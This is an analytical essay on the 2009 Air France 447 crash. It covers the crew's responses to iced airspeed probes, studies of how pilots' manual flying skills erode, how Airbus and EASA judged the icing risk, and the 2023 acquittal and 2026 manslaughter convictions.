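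Alternatively, the crew may have heard the stall warning but not believed it. The two stall warnings in the first ten seconds had stopped almost at once, partly because ice had corrupted the threshold for triggering them, and the flight director crossbars later guided the pilot flying to keep the nose up. Although his colleague had read out the change to alternate law, he may also have overlooked the loss of stall protection and so believed that the aircraft could not stall.

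There is also evidence that he thought the aircraft was flying too fast. He had reduced thrust slightly just before the warning. The arrow on the speed display that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead falsely indicated acceleration as the reading recovered from icing. Pilots also learned to associate buffet with excessive speed, though on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. At about 2:11:42 he said he had the impression of speed, then moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

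His actions do not fit a single diagnosis. Full thrust is a response to a stall, while idle thrust and speedbrakes are responses to flying too fast. The BEA suggests he may also have remembered a pitch angle of 12.5 degrees from the stall warning procedure for take-off, which happened to match what the crossbars were commanding. High thrust and a nose-up attitude can take an aircraft away from danger near the ground, but at 38,000 feet the engines had too little reserve power, and the only way to recover was to lower the nose and descend.

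The pilot not flying was by then mainly trying to get the captain back. At 2:11:37 he took control and moved his stick fully to the left twice, but the pilot flying took control back almost immediately without saying so.

### A warning that stopped as the stall deepened

The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the measured speeds fell below the 60-knot cut-off and the stall warning stopped. The aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute, and its angle of attack was over 40 degrees. The copilots told him that they had lost control and did not understand why. He had not seen the climb, and the aircraft was now close to its altitude when he had left.

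From then on, the warning could have misled a pilot who judged his inputs by it into pulling back when he needed to push forward. When the pilot flying pushed the stick forward, the angle of attack fell a little, the readings became valid and the warning started. It stopped when he pulled back and the readings became invalid again.

It is uncertain how much this affected him. BEA found nose-up inputs coinciding with two of the warning's ten restarts, at about 2:12:52 and 2:13:52. These may have been reactions to the sound, but two cases are weak evidence because he was pulling back for much of the flight. The reversed warning cannot have caused the stall, which developed while the warning was working normally. But it could have discouraged a recovery and, in BEA's view, confused the captain. The investigators thought that by about 2:12, only an extremely determined crew with a good grasp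 of the situation might have recovered.

In August 2011, before the investigation ended, press articles revealed that BEA had removed a draft recommendation on the stall warning from its interim report. BEA replied, in a press release in its *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*, that the recommendation had been premature and that the crew had not reacted appropriately to 54 seconds of uninterrupted warning. But in its final report a year later, BEA asked EASA to arrange a review of how the warning operates at very low measured speeds. The critics were right that the design had a flaw, but BEA was also right that it affected the crew only after they had missed their best chance to recover.

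At 2:12:02 both copilots said they had no valid displays. At about 2:13:47 both were moving their sticks at once, and the pilot flying told his colleague to take the controls. Ground proximity alarms began at 2:14:17. In the last recorded second, the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, and moving forwards at 107 knots. It was therefore descending at an angle of about 45 degrees, with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon. Ignoring wind, this gives an angle of attack of about 61 degrees.

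### What the aircraft would have done without the pitch inputs

The BEA separated the effects of the weather from those of the pilot by feeding his recorded inputs into a simulation of the aircraft and adding gusts until the results matched the flight data. The simulation starts at 2:10:00 and stops at 2:10:54 because the model is not valid in a stall. It shows that a gust caused the first roll, and that the pilot's inputs caused the later rolls and most of the movement in pitch. The turbulence was light and eased from about 2:10:30.

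Without any input from him, the aircraft would gradually have rolled to the left and someone would have had to level the wings, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The speed shown on the captain's side was wrong for only 29 seconds, and once it was correct again the crew could have begun to sort out the fault.

But the crew could not have left the controls alone for long. The thrust was locked below what level flight required, so the aircraft would have kept slowing down. In alternate law, an A330 with too little thrust eventually stalls even if no one touches the stick. The crew needed to add thrust and make small corrections to the roll.

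### How other crews dealt with the same fault

BEA also examined how crews responded to the thirteen earlier cases of lost speed readings, which occurred at five airlines and included four cases at Air France. The autopilot disconnected every time. No flight data or crew account showed anyone applying the memory items or the rest of the procedure. Four crews did not recognize that their airspeed readings were unreliable, and two of these thought the angle-of-attack readings disagreed.

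All thirteen aircraft nevertheless stayed within their flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in which they can fly safely. Apart from five deliberate descents, the largest of 3,500 feet, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. The pilots mostly held a cruise attitude or descended to gain margin. Stall warnings sounded in nine cases. A clear control input caused one, and turbulence caused the others by briefly raising the angle of attack past the warning threshold, which is low at high Mach numbers.

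The crews on these other flights mostly succeeded because they made no large pitch inputs while they worked out what had happened. They did not succeed by following the procedure, and some did things that could have gone badly. In two cases the crew re-engaged the autopilot while two measured speeds agreed with each other but were both wrong. The length of the failure does not explain the better outcomes either. On one of these flights the speed was invalid for more than three minutes, while none of the displays on Air France 447 was wrong for more than about a minute.

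A flight by the Brazilian airline TAM on 12 November 2003 resembled the accident more closely, but BEA left it out of the thirteen because there was no crew report. Ice blocked at least two of the A330's probes at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. Over the next four minutes they made more large inputs, sometimes at the same time. The nose reached 13 degrees above the horizon and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees. The load factor swung between 1.96 g and −0.26 g, and the negative value was enough to lift an unbelted passenger out of the seat.

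Yet the altitude changed by less than 600 feet, because the TAM pilots pushed the nose down hard whenever the stall warning sounded. They first reacted much as the pilot flying on Air France 447 later did, but responded to the warning in the opposite way. The incident showed, more than five years before the accident, that crews could respond to this fault with violent inputs.

BEA also analysed crew reports and statements from seventeen similar events, two of which were among the thirteen. Many crews had considered the stall warning inconsistent with the situation. Some found it hard to choose a procedure among so many alerts. Others concluded that the correct procedure did not apply, because Air France's French title for it referred to "doubtful" airspeed and they were sure that their speeds were wrong.

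### Unusual error or foreseeable response

These cases suggest that some of the Air France crew's actions were more typical than others. None of the thirteen other crews used the procedure either. Distrust of the stall warning was common, though several crews descended after hearing it. Pulling back sharply when the autopilot disconnected was less common, but the TAM pilots also did it. No other crew in the events BEA studied kept making nose-up inputs through a continuous stall warning.

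So the final, fatal part of the response was unusual, but the risk of it was not necessarily negligible. If every crew facing this fault had a one in ten chance of losing control, thirteen in a row would still come through safely about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). With the fifteen additional events from the crew statements, a one in twenty chance gives about the same result. Either figure would be alarming for a fault that airlines were reporting repeatedly. The earlier flights show that most crews could cope, but there were far too few of them to show that nearly all crews would.

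In the BEA's account, the accident began when the probes iced over, which affected the autopilot and the control law. The pilot flying then destabilised the flight path. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, the pilot not flying noticed the climb late, and the pilot flying corrected it too little. They did not recognise the approaching stall and never diagnosed it once it had begun. The investigators cite as explanations the lack of training in high-altitude manual flying, the lack of a display showing the speed fault, the flight director crossbars, the weakened teamwork, and the failure of the airline, manufacturer and authorities to notice that crews were not applying the procedure.

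BEA also criticises the assumption behind the procedure. Designers and regulators had relied on pilots to stabilise the aircraft first and then diagnose the fault. They treated these as two separate defences, but both depended on the same two people, and a surprise that disrupted their flying also disrupted their thinking. BEA describes this as a "common failure mode" of the safety model. The three identical probes had a similar weakness, since one cloud disabled them all.

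The main dissent comes from the Paris appeals court that convicted Airbus and Air France in 2026. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), whereas most of the steps in BEA's sequence are actions or omissions of the crew. Airways' *Air France Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court called the accident a "foretold catastrophe" because the companies could have dealt sooner with known problems in the probes and in pilot training. Sole responsibility would be hard to reconcile with the simulation, in which the pilot's inputs caused the climb, if it were meant to describe the physical events. But the legal judgement is compatible with the flight data, since a company can be responsible for leaving its pilots unprepared for a situation in which they then make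 a serious error.

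## Manual flying skill: lost or never taught

Researchers who study manual flying often cite Air France 447 as a warning. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, name it among several accidents that exposed inadequate manual skills, which they attribute to a lack of recent practice and training. These are different problems, since a pilot may have lost a skill through disuse, known as skill erosion, or may never have learned it. A pilot may also have kept the skill but been unable to use it in the seconds after an unexpected alarm. More hand-flying on ordinary flights would counter erosion, but it would not teach stall recovery, which ordinary flights don't involve, and it would probably do little about surprise.

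Manual flying takes both hand-eye and cognitive skills, and pilots seem to forget the two kinds at different rates. Moving the stick by the right amount is a hand-eye skill. The cognitive skills include recognising that an airspeed reading is false, recalling the procedure for it, and knowing which attitude and thrust will keep the aircraft safe.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument for expecting manual skill to erode is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), written five years before the A320 entered service. It deals mainly with industrial process plants but takes some examples from aircraft cockpits.

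Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails. To take over, he needs manual skill to stabilise the process and knowledge to work out what has gone wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of how large a correction to make and when. An operator who used to control a plant smoothly may therefore set it oscillating after years of monitoring. He then has trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own corrections, and counteracting them adds to his workload. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so he needs more skill than average when he probably has less.

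Knowledge fades too, because people recall more easily what they use often. An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this and acts on minimal information.

She reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. She also suggests that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human to step in, may require the greatest investment in training, because operators get so little practice on the job.

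The paper is an argument with hardly any data of its own. Its description of an operator who makes the process oscillate resembles how the pilot flying overcorrected in roll on Air France 447. But he was also using an unfamiliar control law, so even a pilot in perfect practice might have overcorrected.

### Precision on the approach

Most experiments on skill erosion use an instrument approach, in which the pilot follows a radio beam down to the runway. The display shows, in "dots", how far the aircraft has strayed sideways or vertically from the beam, so researchers can score the flying objectively.

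Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a mainly short-haul airline. In a simulator, they flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, then had to climb away because cloud hid the runway. Examiners rated 78% of the pilots as meeting the airline's desired standard and 22% as weaker but tolerable. All of them had just passed a routine licence check, so passing such a check is poor evidence that a pilot's manual skills are strong.

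Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month kept a steadier speed. The correlation between the number of approaches and the variation in speed was −0.44 after allowing for total flying hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots. Total hours had no detectable effect. Long experience on older, less automated aircraft was associated with gentler control inputs in parts of the exercise, but not with more accurate flying.

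Ebbatson compared recent practice with more than 70 measures of performance, and 12 of the correlations were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about four, so the relationship is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The direction of cause is less clear, because pilots have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may do so more often. That would produce the same correlation even if nobody's skills had eroded.

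Comparing long-haul with short-haul pilots partly avoids this problem, because flight length largely determines how often a pilot lands. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) made this comparison with 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. Each pilot flew a ten-minute simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind under low cloud, without autopilot or flight director. The table gives the averages for the four groups.

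| Group | Pilots | Total flying hours | Landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The long-haul pilots had more flying hours but flew less precisely. Fleet predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, and recent practice mattered more than total hours or the time since flight school. In the 2018 paper, which analyses the same flights, the long-haul pilots' typical sideways error between 1,000 and 270 feet was 0.24 to 0.28 dots, depending on how actively they corrected, against 0.12 to 0.15 for the short-haul pilots. Their vertical error was also about twice as large.

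Long-haul pilots also made larger stick inputs than short-haul pilots. After accounting for other factors, fleet explained 28% of the remaining variance in roll inputs and 20% in pitch inputs. In the same part of the approach, long-haul pilots moved the stick in roll and pitch at once about 46% of the time, compared with 29% for short-haul pilots. Instructors on fly-by-wire aircraft advise against combining inputs because it makes the effect of each harder to see.

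The short-haul pilots flew an A320 simulator and the long-haul pilots an A340 simulator, which weakens the comparison because the A340 is over four times heavier. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, and the researchers assume that pilots can fly both with similar precision. But the researchers concede that they cannot separate the effect of practice on stick inputs from the effect of the aircraft. Having pilots also fly the other fleet's type would have helped settle this, but no group did.

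An earlier analysis, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared only the extremes, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. Seven captains and two first officers strayed more than one dot from the beam, which would have failed them in a licence test. If the two groups were equally skilled, at least seven of the nine failures would fall among the captains by chance about one time in twenty. The average deviations differ more convincingly, with effect sizes of 0.73 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. But the captains were 20 years older on average, and comparing extreme groups makes the effect look larger than it would across all pilots. The sample also appears to overlap with the 126 pilots, so it adds little independent support.

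Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) reports an American test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline transport licence. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear setting off alerts in their airline's flight data monitoring. The article also mentions an analysis at one large airline, where 30% of pilots made excessive, repeated rudder inputs after disconnecting the autopilot on approach.

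None of these studies measured erosion directly, because none followed the same pilots over time. They compared different pilots, or compared pilots with a standard. Ebbatson proposed testing pilots repeatedly as they moved from manual to automated aircraft. The link with recent practice still makes erosion the most likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

### Hand skills and thinking skills

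In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found much the same pattern in working airline pilots. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a simulator for about five hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they left their assigned course on one of 48 occasions and missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on five. With the autopilot on, they never left the course and missed an altitude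 by that much once.

Partial automation caused more trouble than fully manual flying during the climb away from an abandoned approach. Pilots strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions when they followed the flight director and left the thrust to the autothrottle, but only twice when they controlled everything themselves.

The pilots did much worse on the cognitive tasks. Without the flight management computer, which normally handles navigation, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Most could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but they made errors because they did not check the chart, work out where they were or decide what came next.

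The last instrument failure came closer to Air France 447 than anything else in these experiments. The researchers secretly disabled the automatic fault warnings, then blocked the simulated pressure system so that every airspeed display in the cockpit was wrong. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 diagnosed the problem, but 15 also followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, and the others had four to thirteen.

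Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument indications in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures. Attention seems to have mattered more. The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more from the flight tended to have more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76, though from only 16 pilots).

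These results conflict less with the European ones than the papers' titles suggest. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, such as full deflection of the course needle, while the European teams mostly measured deviations of a fraction of a dot. A pilot can become noticeably less precise and still stay within the limits most of the time. Casner and colleagues also call the hand-flying skills they saw somewhat rusty, and say their findings hold only for pilots who had learned those skills thoroughly.

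For Air France 447, the most useful result may be that 14 pilots lowered the nose. The pilots in the experiment seldom practised without automation, but most still had the basic response to a stall warning. The comparison is imperfect because they had volunteered and had already met two instrument failures, so another can hardly have shocked them. Their stall warning was also harder to overlook, because a 747 shakes the control column while the A330 uses a synthetic voice.

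### Hand-flying at cruising altitude

All of these tests took place on arrivals and approaches, but the pilots of Air France 447 had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet. In thin air an aircraft's movements die away more slowly after each control input, and airline pilots almost never practise hand flying at that altitude.

One reason is the vertical spacing between aircraft. In most of the world's airspace between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, reduced vertical separation rules allow aircraft to pass 1,000 feet above or below each other, instead of the 2,000 feet required under older rules. Aircraft need an automatic altitude-holding system to fly there, and under guidance to operators, crews should keep it engaged in level cruise except when, for instance, they meet turbulence or need to retrim the aircraft. A crew whose autopilot fails may fly by hand but has to tell air traffic control. The rules therefore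 allow some hand-flying in cruise but leave pilots little room to practise it.

This limits what we can learn about the accident by comparing fleets. Short-haul pilots get far more practice at landing, but their aircraft cruise in the same airspace under the same rules. For manual flying at high altitude, there may be no well-practised group of airline pilots to compare the crew with.

Simulators could have filled the gap, but the aircraft's training manual stated that envelope protection made it unnecessary to train crews to recover from upsets, meaning extreme attitudes and stalls. This reasoning works for normal law but not for alternate law, which lacks the stall protection. Bainbridge warned about a similar situation, in which automation works so well that training for its absence seems unnecessary. The argument for dropping the training was partly sound, because simulator time is limited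 and crews will rarely need the skill in an aircraft that rarely leaves normal law.

### The crew's records

BEA lists each pilot's recent flying and training in detail.

| | Captain | Pilot not flying | Pilot flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying hours in the previous six months | 346 | 204 | 368 |
| Landings in the previous six months | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| Take-offs in the previous six months | 15 | 11 | 18 |
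| Landings in the previous 30 days | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The captain and the pilot flying averaged about three landings a month, like the long-haul pilots in the European study. The pilot not flying averaged one and a half. In May 2008 he had taken an additional post in the airline's flight crew division that involved work at its operations centre. Before the trip to Rio de Janeiro, he had last landed an A330 on 9 March. He flew the outward leg as pilot flying to regain the recent experience he needed to keep his ratings on both the A330 and the A340.

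The number of landings is only a rough guide to how much a pilot flies by hand, because pilots disconnect the autopilot at different points. If the pilot flying had flown by hand for five minutes around each of his 34 take-offs and landings, for example, he would have hand-flown for just under three of his 368 flight hours in six months, nearly all of it close to the ground in normal law.

The captain had flown older airliners, including the Caravelle, the A300 and the Boeing 737-200, none of which has fly-by-wire controls like the A320's. Both copilots had gone straight from training to the A320, in 1998 and 2004. Bainbridge's worry about later generations therefore fits the two copilots, who were at the controls when the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting.

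The captain had also had more relevant training. His A300 course in 1990, almost two decades before the accident, included a simulated stall from level flight at 33,000 feet. A session on doubtful airspeed in February 1997 also included a study of flight at 35,000 feet. However, he returned to the cockpit only after the aircraft had stalled. The copilots' records list no stall exercise at cruising altitude. The pilot not flying had one stall exercise on record, which was part of his A320 course in 1998 and dealt with buffet in alternate law.

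All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season. The pilot flying did his on 2 February 2009, four months before the accident, and the pilot not flying did his on 6 December 2008. It may have been the copilots' first, since Air France had not included one in their A320 courses. But they did not practise handling the fault manually at high altitude in this training.

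### What can be said about these three men

Nobody measured how well any of the three flew by hand earlier in his career, so a decline in ability can't be shown. The captain failed his first line test on the A330, in January 2007, and passed after a month of further training. That failure shows how he coped with a new type, but it isn't evidence that he had once been better. The copilots' recent checks record no failures, though Ebbatson's results show how much pilots who pass can differ.

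Data on other pilots can only partly replace this missing baseline. The crew landed about as rarely as pilots who flew less precisely on average, so it is reasonable to suspect that their hand skills were rusty. It does not follow that rustiness caused the accident. Suppose that a lack of recent practice multiplies the chance of losing control after such a fault by a factor R, and does so for all crews alike. Of the out-of-practice crews who lose control, the share who would have kept it with more practice is

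(R − 1) / R

The share is half if R is 2 and a sixth if R is 1.2. None of the studies estimates R, because they measured small deviations on routine manoeuvres rather than loss of control. The thirteen earlier crews who lost their speed readings probably landed about as rarely, and all of them kept control. Ordinary long-haul rustiness was therefore not enough by itself, though erosion may still have contributed.

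The flight data also count against poor hand control as the main problem. The pilot flying stopped the rolling within about 45 seconds, despite the unfamiliar control law. His fatal error was to keep raising the nose after the stall warning began, and a pilot with excellent fine control could have done the same if he had misunderstood the situation. Basic flying courses teach pilots to lower the nose in a stall, and the pilot flying also held a glider licence, so he had very likely known this response once. It is impossible to tell from the recordings whether he had forgotten it or still knew it but could not connect it with what he was seeing and hearing.

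A gap in training better explains the copilots' difficulty in handling the aircraft at high altitude in alternate law than a loss of skill does. Their records contain no sign that they had ever learned to fly it in those conditions, and ordinary flying gave them almost no chance to learn.

The crew's failure to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed is harder to classify as a skill lost or never taught. Both copilots had practised the procedure in the six months before the accident. The pilot flying had done so four months earlier, and Mengelkoch and colleagues found that procedural memory fades significantly within that time, so he may have forgotten parts of it. Surprise may have kept him from recalling it, or a single session may have been too little to learn it properly. But no crew in the thirteen earlier cases is known to have applied the procedure either, and it seems unlikely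 that all of them had forgotten it. More probably, the training had not taught pilots to recognise the fault from the confusing set of alarms it produces in cruise.

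## How the icing risk was judged before and after the crash

Before June 2009, Airbus, Air France and EASA all knew that ice could cause an A330 to lose its speed readings in cruise. They had a procedure for the fault and a growing number of reports of it, and they judged that the aircraft could safely keep flying. That judgement depended largely on how severe they thought the fault was.

### Four classes of severity

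Under the certification rules for large aircraft, a manufacturer sorts each possible failure into one of four classes by its effect on the flight. The worse the effect, the less often the rules allow the failure to occur.

| Class | Effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | about 10⁻⁵ |
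| Hazardous (the BEA's English text has "critical") | Much smaller margins, or so much work that the crew may not perform their tasks accurately or completely | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

A loss of instruments is major if crews will reliably cope with it and hazardous if they may not. Airbus classed a sudden drop in several airspeed readings as major, reasoning that crews had been trained in the procedure for it. EASA likewise assumed, for failures in general, that pilots had basic handling skills and the training to apply the flight manual's checklists and procedures.

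But Airbus and EASA were relying on training whose content neither they nor the certification process had specified. In 2004 a joint board of European aviation authorities evaluated the A330 and found no need for specific training in its failure conditions. Certification did not take into account the exercises that airlines chose to run.

### Who received the reports

The class also affected who was told about a fault. Airlines reported incidents to Airbus, where a panel of specialists reviewed them every week. If an incident pointed to an "unsafe condition", Airbus had to tell EASA within 72 hours of identifying it. EASA could then issue an airworthiness directive, which makes a repair or a change of procedure compulsory. Airbus could analyse and close the other incidents itself.

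The proposed definition of an unsafe condition includes a workload so heavy that the crew may not perform their tasks accurately or completely, which is almost word for word the definition of a hazardous failure. If the loss of airspeed had been rated hazardous, reports of it would therefore very probably have gone to EASA. Because it was rated major, Airbus had no duty to pass them on. In November 2007, EASA audited how Airbus handled incidents and found the overall organisation satisfactory.

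### From a closed issue to an unexplained rise

France's civil aviation authority, the DGAC, had already responded to the fault between 1999 and 2001, when it asked for several changes after events on all types of Airbus and simulator tests. Airbus added memory items to the procedure, the DGAC ordered that the flight manual include the procedure, and airlines had to replace the oldest A330 probes. In October 2001 Airbus and the DGAC considered the matter closed for the time being.

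EASA took over responsibility in September 2003, though DGAC staff continued to do part of the work until November 2005. When EASA received the A330 files that month, it learned of one loss of speed in cruise, from 2003, which the DGAC was still analysing. It heard of no others on the A330 or A340 for almost three years.

Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus about 16 incidents in cruise in which water or ice may have blocked at least two probes. Four happened from 2005 to 2007, nine in 2008 and three in early 2009. Airbus found that the stall warning had sounded in six of the 16 incidents, and it linked three of those warnings to a pilot's control input. It concluded that the systems had worked as designed in every incident, and it kept the "major" rating.

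EASA learned of the problem's return through an airline. After two such incidents, Air Caraïbes decided to replace its probes, and its director wrote to ask the DGAC for its position. The DGAC forwarded his letter to EASA on 17 September 2008 and asked whether EASA planned to make the newer Thales probe compulsory. EASA asked Airbus for a review, which Airbus gave at a meeting on 10 and 11 December.

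Airbus presented 17 cases of temporary blockage on A330s and A340s since 2003, nine of them in 2008, and could not explain the sudden increase. It told EASA that the recent events had brought no new information and that the fleet's airworthiness was unaffected. When Airbus and EASA met again in March 2009, there were no new cases, and EASA asked for a yearly review of how often blockages occurred. On 30 March EASA wrote to the DGAC that the events of 2008 had not changed its position, and the rating stayed at major and the newer probe remained optional.

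The events seem to have brought new information. Airbus had counted eight cases in the five years to 2007 and then nine in a single year, an increase that is hard to attribute to chance. Something about the probes, the routes, the weather or the reporting had probably changed, and nobody knew which. A yearly review was a reasonable way to follow a gradual trend, but it was a slow response to a fault that had just become much more frequent.

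Air France's A330 and A340 crews filed nine safety reports of unreliable speeds between May 2008 and March 2009, seven of which mentioned the stall warning. Two of the captains added that the failure could be destabilising because the crew had to make sense of several faults at once. After the accident, the airline searched its recorded flight data and found six more incidents that crews had not reported. Crews had therefore reported only nine of at least fifteen incidents, and Airbus's total of 17 was probably too low as well.

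From September 2008, Air France repeatedly asked Airbus for a solution. Airbus replied that ice crystals were probably blocking the probes, that the newer Thales model was unlikely to help, and that nothing could eliminate the risk. In April 2009, after Thales had compared the two models in a wind tunnel, Airbus reported that the newer one seemed significantly better and offered Air France an in-service trial. It also described ice-crystal icing as a new phenomenon, although its own probe specification had covered ice crystals since 1995.

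Air France decided to skip the trial and replace the probes on all its A330s and A340s. Its safety managers closed the matter on 19 May. The first batch of probes arrived on 26 May, and mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the accident.

### The weak premise

Airbus and EASA never set out their case as a formal argument, but it can be reconstructed from their decisions:

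1. Ice occasionally blocks several probes in cruise, usually for a minute or two.
2. The aircraft then behaves as designed, and the pilots can still control it.
3. The crew, who have training in the procedure, keep the aircraft stable until the speeds return.
4. The fault is therefore major, which makes it acceptable at rates of up to about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
5. The reported rate is far below that.
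6. So the fleet can keep flying, and airlines can decide for themselves whether to change the probes.

Most of this assessment was correct. The blockages were short, and the computers worked as designed. The rate was also well below the limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The ATSB counted more than 28 million flight hours for the A330 and A340, and 17 cases in 28 million hours is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The true rate was higher, because crews did not report every case and all the cases Airbus presented dated from 2003 or later, but it would have to be about 16 times the calculated rate to reach the limit.

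The assessment depended heavily on how the fault was classed. If it had been classed as hazardous, the same 17 cases would have put it six times over the limit. Under a major rating, even the increase in 2008 was no cause for alarm, because a fleet flying 3 million hours a year could have thirty such events annually and still comply.

The risk judgement therefore depended on the premise about the crew, and the evidence for that premise was poor. The BEA later found that no crew in the thirteen earlier events is known to have applied the procedure. Training did little to prepare crews for the fault in cruise. Air France's simulator exercise was set just after take-off, in normal law and without any alarm. Airbus's exercise also began at low altitude, with the first faults at 900 feet. Air France's briefing booklet did mention loss of control after a crew failed to detect false speeds, but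 on aircraft with traditional flight controls.

Airbus's advice weakened the premise further. When Air France asked about the procedure in September 2008, Airbus replied that pilots should perform the memory items only if safety was compromised, and it did not consider safety compromised in cruise. Yet the memory items were the part of the procedure that immediately gave pilots a safe attitude and thrust. In a 2004 bulletin for crews, Airbus had also listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of false airspeed readings. But in the six incidents where the warning sounded, analysis showed that the angle of attack had been high enough to justify it.

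The safe outcomes did not support the rating in the way Airbus needed, though they seemed to. The finding that the systems had worked as designed applied to the equipment, but the doubtful part of the design was the handover to the pilots. The earlier crews had recovered without using the procedure, so their success showed only that many crews could get through the fault without it, which is a much weaker safeguard than a practised response.

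The seventeen recoveries were also too small a sample. If the total risk of losing an aircraft after this fault has to stay within the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the fault occurs at 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, no more than about one crew in 600 may lose control. Even several times as many recoveries would be far too few to show that the rate is that low.

Some people at Airbus had understood the danger. At a conference for airlines in 2008, the company gave a presentation on unreliable speeds that focused on startle, the risk of stalling at high altitude, and the possibility of confusing stall buffet with the buffet caused by excessive speed. These were three of the main difficulties that investigators later considered in the Air France 447 crash. Airbus warned its customers but did not revise the rating, although each difficulty was a reason to doubt that crews would cope.

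### The case for the defence

The decision was still less careless than it looks in hindsight. Every earlier flight had landed safely. The probes exceeded the legal requirements for icing. Airbus had a procedure for unreliable speeds, included an exercise on it in its standard course for new A330 pilots, and had discussed the problem at about ten airline conferences since 1998. Practising near the ground also made sense, because pilots cannot rehearse a procedure in every phase of flight and have the least room for error just after take-off.

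There was also no obvious remedy. Until the spring of 2009, Airbus had little evidence that the newer Thales probe would do better in ice crystals, and a compulsory replacement might have been expensive and changed nothing. EASA had looked at the same 17 cases and reached the same conclusion.

This is a good defence of the decision not to order new probes but a weaker one of the rating, because airlines did not need a better probe to improve training. They could have added an exercise at cruising altitude, with the alarms and in alternate law, while engineers were still looking for the cause. Air France had the equipment. Its representative, Pascal Weil, told the appeals court that the airline could have trained crews at high altitude but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary" (Marchand, 2026, *Air France, Airbus guilty of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*).

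### The acquittal of 2023

Investigating judges dropped the criminal case against Air France and Airbus in August 2019, but in May 2021 a Paris appeals court ordered both companies to stand trial, and the trial court acquitted them on 17 April 2023, according to the chronology published by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). By the end of that first trial, even the prosecutors thought there was too little evidence to convict.

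The trial court did find negligence. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports that Judge Sylvie Daunis listed four negligent acts by Airbus. Among other things, the company had not ordered the probes replaced, had not combined several airlines' reports to see the wider pattern, and had designed a cockpit display that gave pilots less detail about the alerts than ground engineers received. Firstpost's *France* adds that the court accused Airbus of "withholding information" from airlines. Air France had failed to remind its pilots of the earlier incidents.

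The case failed on causation. French courts can convict a company of manslaughter for a fault that contributed only indirectly to a death, but the causal link must be certain. "A probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterize an offense," Daunis said. Both companies remained liable for damages under civil law.

Her reasoning is understandable, since nobody could prove that different probes would have stayed clear of ice in that cloud, or that a reminder about earlier incidents would have changed how the pilot flying used his stick. But with so many contributing factors, it may be impossible to prove that correcting any one of them would have prevented the accident, even if better decisions by the companies would very likely have done so.

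### The convictions of 2026

The prosecution appealed ten days later and asked for convictions at the second trial in the autumn of 2025. On 21 May 2026 the appeals court found both companies guilty and fined them €225,000 each, the maximum, plus the costs of the proceedings. According to Insurance Journal, the fine equals a few minutes' revenue for either company.

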